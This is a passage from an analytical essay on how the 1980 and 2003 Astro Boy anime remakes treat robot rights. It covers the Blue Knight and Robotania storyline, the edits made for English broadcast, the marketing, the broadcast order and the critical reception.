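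Episode 40 gives a more personal explanation for Lamp's hatred of robots. He sets off a volcano to try to sink a cruise ship hosting an award ceremony for robots. The volcano turns out to be on the island where he was stranded years earlier after a plane crash, and where a robot called Friend saved his life. This makes his hatred look more like guilt or grief than fear. Remembering Friend doesn't change his politics, and two episodes later he accepts a weapon from Tenma and attacks the Blue Knight's refuge for robots on an artificial island.

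### The Blue Knight remade

The 2003 Blue Knight keeps his old name, Blue Bon, but has a different past. In episode 32 he remembers working for Hamegg as a repair robot at Robot Crush, a secret fighting show in space. He mended robots so they could be smashed again, until Hamegg threw them away. When he tried to free them, Hamegg threw him into space too, and Tenma's robot double Shadow found and rebuilt him.

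In the manga, the Blue Knight's hatred starts with the murder of his brother and sister. Here it starts at work, which suits a story about robots' legal standing better because the same thing could happen to any robot Hamegg buys. This origin also makes him a plausible leader. In episode 38, a robot girl named Emily asks him to turn her into a fighter after Katari's raiders seize her parents. The raiders plan to remove the family's artificial brains and use them for manual labour. Astro objects to her becoming a weapon but can offer her no legal way to get her parents back.

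The Blue Knight is ready to kill by the time the island is attacked in episode 42. Lamp holds the switch to a bomb that will wipe out the robots, and killing him seems to be the only way to stop it. Astro tries to protect both sides. In the manga, Astro has joined the rebels by this point, but in the 2003 series he takes neither side, even when the authorities come for his family.

### From Ena's fall to Robotania

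The final crisis begins in episode 45 with Kipp, a GP IV robot who works as a gardener on the estate of Duke Red, a general. Kipp is the best friend of Red's young daughter, Ena. (In the English version, Kipp and Ena are named Jake and Hannah.) Red believes that robots can't feel anything and is disgusted that Ena spends time with one, so he orders Kipp to leave in the middle of the night for a mining camp. According to Astro Boy Wiki, Kipp leaves his potted plant outside Ena's bedroom as he goes, and she wakes up and finds him. She hurries off to plead with her father, trips while carrying the plant, and falls down the stairs.

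Accounts differ on who first blames Kipp, perhaps because the Japanese and English versions handle the scene differently. In one account, the butler sees Ena's accident, thinks Kipp pushed her, and tells everyone. In Astro Boy Wiki's version, Red finds Ena unconscious and Kipp at the top of the stairs, and assumes Kipp pushed her. Either way, the accusation starts as a mistake, unlike Katari's plots, and people believe it because revenge seems a likely motive for a robot who has just lost his home. That motive is inconsistent with Red's own view that robots have no feelings to hurt.

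Ena is in a coma and can't clear Kipp. A trial ends with an order to scrap him and every other GP IV. The sword test in the manga follows the same logic, that robots built alike must be equally guilty. A police squad of robot officers has to drag their fellow robots away. The Blue Knight frees the prisoners and declares he is finished with humans.

In episode 46 the Blue Knight gathers his followers in Antarctica and proclaims the nation of Robotania. The humans take this for an uprising. Lamp pushes for the dismantling of all thinking robots as a safety measure, and the authorities agree to an order that includes Astro and Uran. The press treats Ochanomizu as an enemy of humanity for opposing it. Inspector Tawashi has to arrest Astro, but Ochanomizu secretly lets Astro go to Antarctica to reason with the Blue Knight. Ena wakes up and is horrified to learn what her fall has led to.

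Red leads the attack in episode 47, and Ena and Reno chase after him to explain. Back in the city, the authorities prepare to dismantle Uran and the others. Red activates a satellite weapon that could destroy Robotania in an instant, but Astro and the Blue Knight save it in episode 48. Ena reaches her father and tells him that Kipp never touched her. Tawashi's team discovers that the anti-robot side faked the film that supposedly proved a robot rebellion.

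The truth does not end the war, because the fighting has created new hatred and neither side can easily stop. Ochanomizu tells Astro that only he can end it, and Astro goes to persuade the Blue Knight. Kipp helps by telling the Blue Knight that he respects his goal but was happy with his old life and would like to go back to Ena. Some of the other robots then stop fighting and go home as well.

### Where the robots end up

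Astro Boy Online describes the Blue Knight taking his followers into space to look for a planet where they can build their nation in peace, and calls this a happier ending than the manga's. It is happier for him, since he survives and his followers aren't taken to a scrapyard. The robots choose to leave, but they do so after humans have nearly wiped them out, and they get to govern themselves only by going somewhere without humans.

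The robots who stay end up with better relations with humans but no clear new rights. The mass dismantling stops. According to Astro Boy Wiki, Lamp's investors abandon him in episode 49, which leaves his movement without money, and in the last episode Red, Ena and Kipp stand together in a crowd listening to Ochanomizu talk about the war. But no Robot Bill of Rights follows, and the robots most likely to have demanded one have left. Kipp returns to a household whose master could send him to a mining camp overnight, and he is protected now by Red's change of mind.

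## How the remakes were edited, sold and received

Japanese viewers saw the war over Robotania in February and March 2004, while Americans were still watching episodes that had aired in Japan the previous spring and summer. The English version of the war is dated September 2007. The English versions of the 1980 series left out the episode that explains why Atlas turns against humans. Foreign audiences therefore often judged the remakes without seeing some of the episodes that deal most directly with how humans treat robots.

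### Ratings, a theme song and a prize

The three series are hard to compare by audience size because figures for the remakes are hard to find. The 1963 series peaked above 40% in the Nielsen ratings, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Tezuka Osamu the Dawn of TV animation*. Mike Toole writes in *The Astro Boy Next Door* (2015), a column for the website Anime News Network, that the 1980 series did well on Japanese television, but he gives no figures. Warner Bros.'s *Legendary Japanese Icon “Astro Boy” Coming To Kids’ WB! In 2003-2004 Season* (2003) reports "encouraging ratings" for the 2003 series, also without figures. It is a press release promoting the American broadcast, issued less than four weeks after the Japanese premiere.

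The music in the 1980 series annoyed some viewers. The producers commissioned a new opening theme from the composer Yasuo Higuchi and played the demo tape to an overseas buyer, who asked, "What part of this is Atom?" They went back to the 1963 song in a modern arrangement, so a foreign customer had influenced the remake before it was dubbed. Viewers complained to Tezuka and the station that they wanted the original version. The complaints show how attached people were to the old song, but they were not about the stories.

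The 2003 series was one of three winners for best television anime at the Tokyo International Anime Fair, with *Gundam Seed* and *Fullmetal Alchemist*, according to AnimeNation's *Results of 2004 Tokyo Anime Awards* (2004). It won none of the separate awards for directing, writing, design or music. The prize is good evidence that people in the industry thought well of the series. The list gives no reasons for the awards, so it doesn't show whether they admired the treatment of robots in particular.

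Other signs of enthusiasm in Japan have the same limitation. Web Japan, a site about Japanese life and culture, describes a railway platform where passengers could hear the theme tune, and attributes this and many other tributes to "great affection" for a lovable robot. Yoshihiro Shimizu, general manager of Tezuka Productions, connected Astro with national recovery. In *Heart of Japanese Animation Beats in a Robot Boy*, a newspaper article reposted on the Apolyton forum, he recalls that Japan still had ruins in 1951 and that people were working to build a better future. Someone could love Astro for any of these reasons without thinking much about the robot law.

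### The 1980 series in English

Tezuka Productions and Nippon Television organised the first English dub in 1982. It had its longest run in Australia, where it aired from 1983 to 1998. According to Astro Boy Wiki's *Astro Boy (1980)*, the series was particularly popular in the Philippines and Canada.

Only a few stations in the United States carried the 1980 remake. One was WTGI, which served the Philadelphia and Wilmington area and showed it on weekday mornings in 1986. The original 1963 series had aired in more than 40 American cities, according to Warner Bros.

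The Los Angeles Times' *Astro Boy as role model* (2009) blames a "pedestrian English dub" for the lack of excitement. Toole calls the same dub, which is on the American DVDs, good and solid, with minimal changes. Limited syndication seems a likelier explanation than the voices, since Australian stations kept using this dub for fifteen years.

Canada got a separate dub in 1985, possibly to meet rules on domestic content. It aired on CBC and later on Global TV. Twelve-year-old Steven Bednarski voiced Astro, and most of the characters had new names. Dr. Ochanomizu, for example, became Professor Peabody. Toole finds the episodes fairly faithful apart from the names and "a lot of weird little edits". At the end of each episode, Astro reportedly described his adventure to a computer called Geronimo and got one detail wrong, and a narrator invited children to spot the mistake.

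Both English versions ran to 51 episodes instead of 52 because the editors combined the first two into a single half-hour. To make room, they cut the story of Atlas's origin, so English-speaking viewers never saw Livian's kindness to Atlas or her destruction. Atlas still returned later as an adult who looked down on humans, but viewers had not seen the events that led him to that view. This was probably the most damaging cut to either remake's treatment of robots, because it turned a character whom humans had wronged into something much closer to an ordinary villain.

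The English versions also removed some of the violence, including a scene in "Lilly on Peligro Island" in which Astro's head comes off. In "Blackie Young", the editors cut footage of a gang destroying a robot guard and the factory owner. This was reasonable for an audience of small children, but it also made the series' one openly anti-robot organisation look less dangerous.

Viewers can now see the footage the editors cut. The Australian company Madman Entertainment included the two opening episodes uncut on its DVD set, in Japanese with subtitles. Manga Entertainment's set trimmed the Japanese soundtrack to match the shortened English episode. The video site Viki later carried all 52 episodes with subtitles.

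Toole thinks the 1980 series is one of the most consistently good-looking television anime of its decade, but "awfully talky and preachy at times". The Los Angeles Times has nearly the opposite complaint, that the action scenes lack pizazz. Toole probably objects to the speeches rather than the moral itself, since he recommends the two episodes about Pluto for their portrait of a troubled antagonist, and those episodes are as much about the wrongness of fighting as any in the series.

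### How Sony and Warner Bros. sold the 2003 series

The American sales material for the 2003 series presented robots as both victims and attackers. Warner Bros. announced on 30 April 2003 that Kids' WB, its children's programming block, would show 26 episodes. In the announcement, Astro must fight for justice "in a society that scorns his kind", and in the same paragraph he is described as mankind's only hope against an "onslaught of wicked robots".

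Sony used much of the same wording that September in *Sony names Bandai master toy licensee for Astro Boy* (2003), a press release on Anime News Network. Here Astro fights for justice and peace "for humans and robots alike", but the attackers are now "rebellious" instead of wicked. Animation World Network's *SPTI's Astro Boy Premieres US NATPE Weekend* shows that Sony's international sales arm also used the line about a society that scorns robots. Warner Bros. and Sony therefore both sold the series as a story about prejudice as well as dangerous machines, probably because they were working from the same text.

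Neither Warner Bros. nor Sony mentioned an organised movement against robots in its announcement, although by the time of Sony's, Japanese viewers had already seen Katari sabotage the robot farm and Acetylene Lamp lead his first demonstrations. Tezuka Productions' outline says that people persecute robots because anti-robot factions have conspired against them. Warner Bros. instead attributed the attacks to robots that rebel and others that "evil forces" manipulate. A parent reading either announcement would expect a hero who protects people from bad robots, which fits many early episodes but is a poor guide to the second half of the series.

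### The argument over tone

The director, Kazuya Konaka, said in 2003 that the American side saw Astro Boy as a bright, cheerful action-adventure in black and white, and had doubts about a theme as serious as the original's. The Americans were remembering a version of the 1963 series that other Americans had already softened. Fred Ladd, who adapted it for NBC's syndication business, told the New York Daily News (2004) that he often had to change the Japanese dialogue, such as changing "he's dead" to "he's unconscious". According to the Los Angeles Times, the dub also simplified the stories and cut most scenes showing violence or racial minorities. If Konaka is right, those 1960s edits were still influencing what American partners wanted forty years later.

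Marc Handler, the American story editor, gave a different account. He said in *Heart of Japanese Animation Beats in a Robot Boy* that only Astro can make peace between the two sides. Generals, politicians and adults can't solve the problem, he said, and "it takes the pure heart of the child". His description fits the Robotania episodes quite well, with Duke Red as the general and Lamp as the politician, and he doesn't sound like someone who wanted the conflict removed.

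The writing credits also make it hard to divide the teams into serious Japanese and cheerful Americans. Handler wrote episode 38, about the robot girl Emily and her captured parents. Pamela Hickey and Dennys McCoy wrote episode 15, about the group that wants people to fear thinking robots. Konaka may well have been describing executives or the early discussions more than the American writers.

### What changed in the American version

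According to Sony's press release, Joe D'Ambrosia supervised the series' "transcreation", an adaptation that goes further than translation, for American viewers. The New York Daily News describes his job as making sure the series was appropriate for young American children.

Toole is scathing about the result. He reports that the Americans replaced the orchestral score with techno and cropped the widescreen picture to fit older, squarer televisions. (Japanese viewers didn't see the full picture either, because the station there had asked for a slightly narrower one.) The Americans also rewrote the dialogue to Sony's specifications. According to Toole, Astro could never be wrong or show doubt because he was a hero.

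This change matters most for a story about robot rights, but Toole compares no scenes to show how far it went. He is also careless with some details. For example, he attributes all the storyboards to Osamu Dezaki, but the credits list other people for nearly all of them. The rule can't have applied to the plot, unless the Americans completely rewrote the episode in which Astro fights Pluto because he wrongly thinks Pluto hurt Uran. But new dialogue could make Astro sound sure of himself where the Japanese Astro hesitates.

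Astro's uncertainty matters most once the Blue Knight arrives, because Astro has no good answer for a robot like Emily. If he can't feel doubt, the Blue Knight becomes another opponent to correct. The argument works much better if Astro suspects his friend may have a point.

Several English episode titles also replaced feelings with action. "Robot Hatred", the episode about Lamp's past, became "Escape from Volcano Island". "Emily's Wish" became "Battle-Bot", and "The Robot That Yearned to Be Human" became "Undercover". But the Americans didn't do this every time. They changed "Protect the Artificial Intelligence!" to "Only a Machine", which is closer to the insult at the centre of that episode.

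### What the broadcast dates show

Kids' WB first showed the series on 17 January 2004, after its order had shrunk to 25 episodes, according to Anime News Network's *Astro Boy Joins Kids'WB January 17th* (2003). Toole remembers it lasting five or six weeks there before it moved to Cartoon Network and later to Jetix, another children's channel. The sequence of the English episodes supports his complaint about it.

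| Episode | Japanese date | English date |
|---|---|---|
| 13, the creation of Uran | 6 July 2003 | 1 April 2004 |
| 17, the arrival of Pluto | 3 August 2003 | 29 March 2004 |
| 26, the Blue Knight's first appearance | 5 October 2003 | 6 April 2004 |
| 32, the Blue Knight's past | 16 November 2003 | 30 March 2004 |
| 45, Ena's fall | 22 February 2004 | 8 September 2007 |
| 46, the founding of Robotania | 29 February 2004 | 15 September 2007 |
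| 48, the end of the war | 14 March 2004 | 29 September 2007 |

By these dates, the episode in which Uran befriends Pluto aired three days before the one in which Dr. Ochanomizu builds her, and viewers learned the Blue Knight's secret a week before the episode that introduces him. Some of the dates are doubtful, since four episodes are listed as first airing in English on 30 March 2004. But even if a few are wrong, this was a bad order for a series in which one injustice leads to the next. When Hamegg throws a repair robot into space, for example, viewers need to know already who that robot has become.

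The American version appears to have been completed in 2007, though Toole writes that it was "never actually finished". New episodes stopped in late April 2004 with 21 still to come. Those episodes have weekly English air dates from May to October 2007, this time in the Japanese order, and Rotten Tomatoes also dates a second season to May 2007. Sony sold the complete series on DVD in its American edit as well. Toole may have been thinking of the first run, or may never have noticed the second, which began more than three years after the premiere and with far less publicity.

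The 25 episodes Kids' WB ordered would not have reached the war anyway, because in the Japanese sequence the Blue Knight first appears just after the 25th. The delay also left Bandai's toys with little support from the broadcasts, because the company planned to release them in autumn 2004, months after the first run of new episodes had stopped.

### What the critics had seen

The most enthusiastic review of the 2003 series came out when only nine episodes had aired in Japan. Zac Bertschy, writing for Anime News Network on 6 June 2003, gave the series the top grade in every category and called it perfect. Several of those nine episodes dealt with hostility to robots, so Bertschy could have seen that prejudice would be one of the subjects, but the Blue Knight did not appear until four months later.

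Toole had seen more of the 2003 series, the first couple of dozen episodes, but not the ending. It is his favourite version, and he praises its "surprisingly biting social commentary about robot rights". He watched some of the episodes on discs imported from South Korea, which were largely uncut and had English subtitles, because the American DVDs kept Sony's changes. His praise is the clearest evidence that a foreign critic took up the robot-rights theme.

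Video Librarian's *Astro Boy the Complete Series*, a review of the American DVDs, suggests that some of the theme also came through in the edited version. The review describes a world where people and robots "warily coexist" and Astro serves as both a superhero and a peacemaker between them. That is a fair summary of the premise, but it does not address what robots are owed.

Many other people seem to have missed the theme or not cared much about it. The Los Angeles Times describes the 2003 remake as a lavish production that aired only a few episodes on American television in 2004, and says it lacked the naive charm of the 1963 series, which many fans still consider definitive. The Rotten Tomatoes summary says Astro saves the world from "villains and evil robots", but also mentions that he faces criticism for being a robot himself. Fewer than 50 users have rated the series there.

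Some of Toole's friends tracked down the whole series and complained that it got a little too dark towards the end. Toole still hadn't seen those episodes, but he doubted this was a fault. He owned all 23 volumes of the English manga and thought the manga was already dark.
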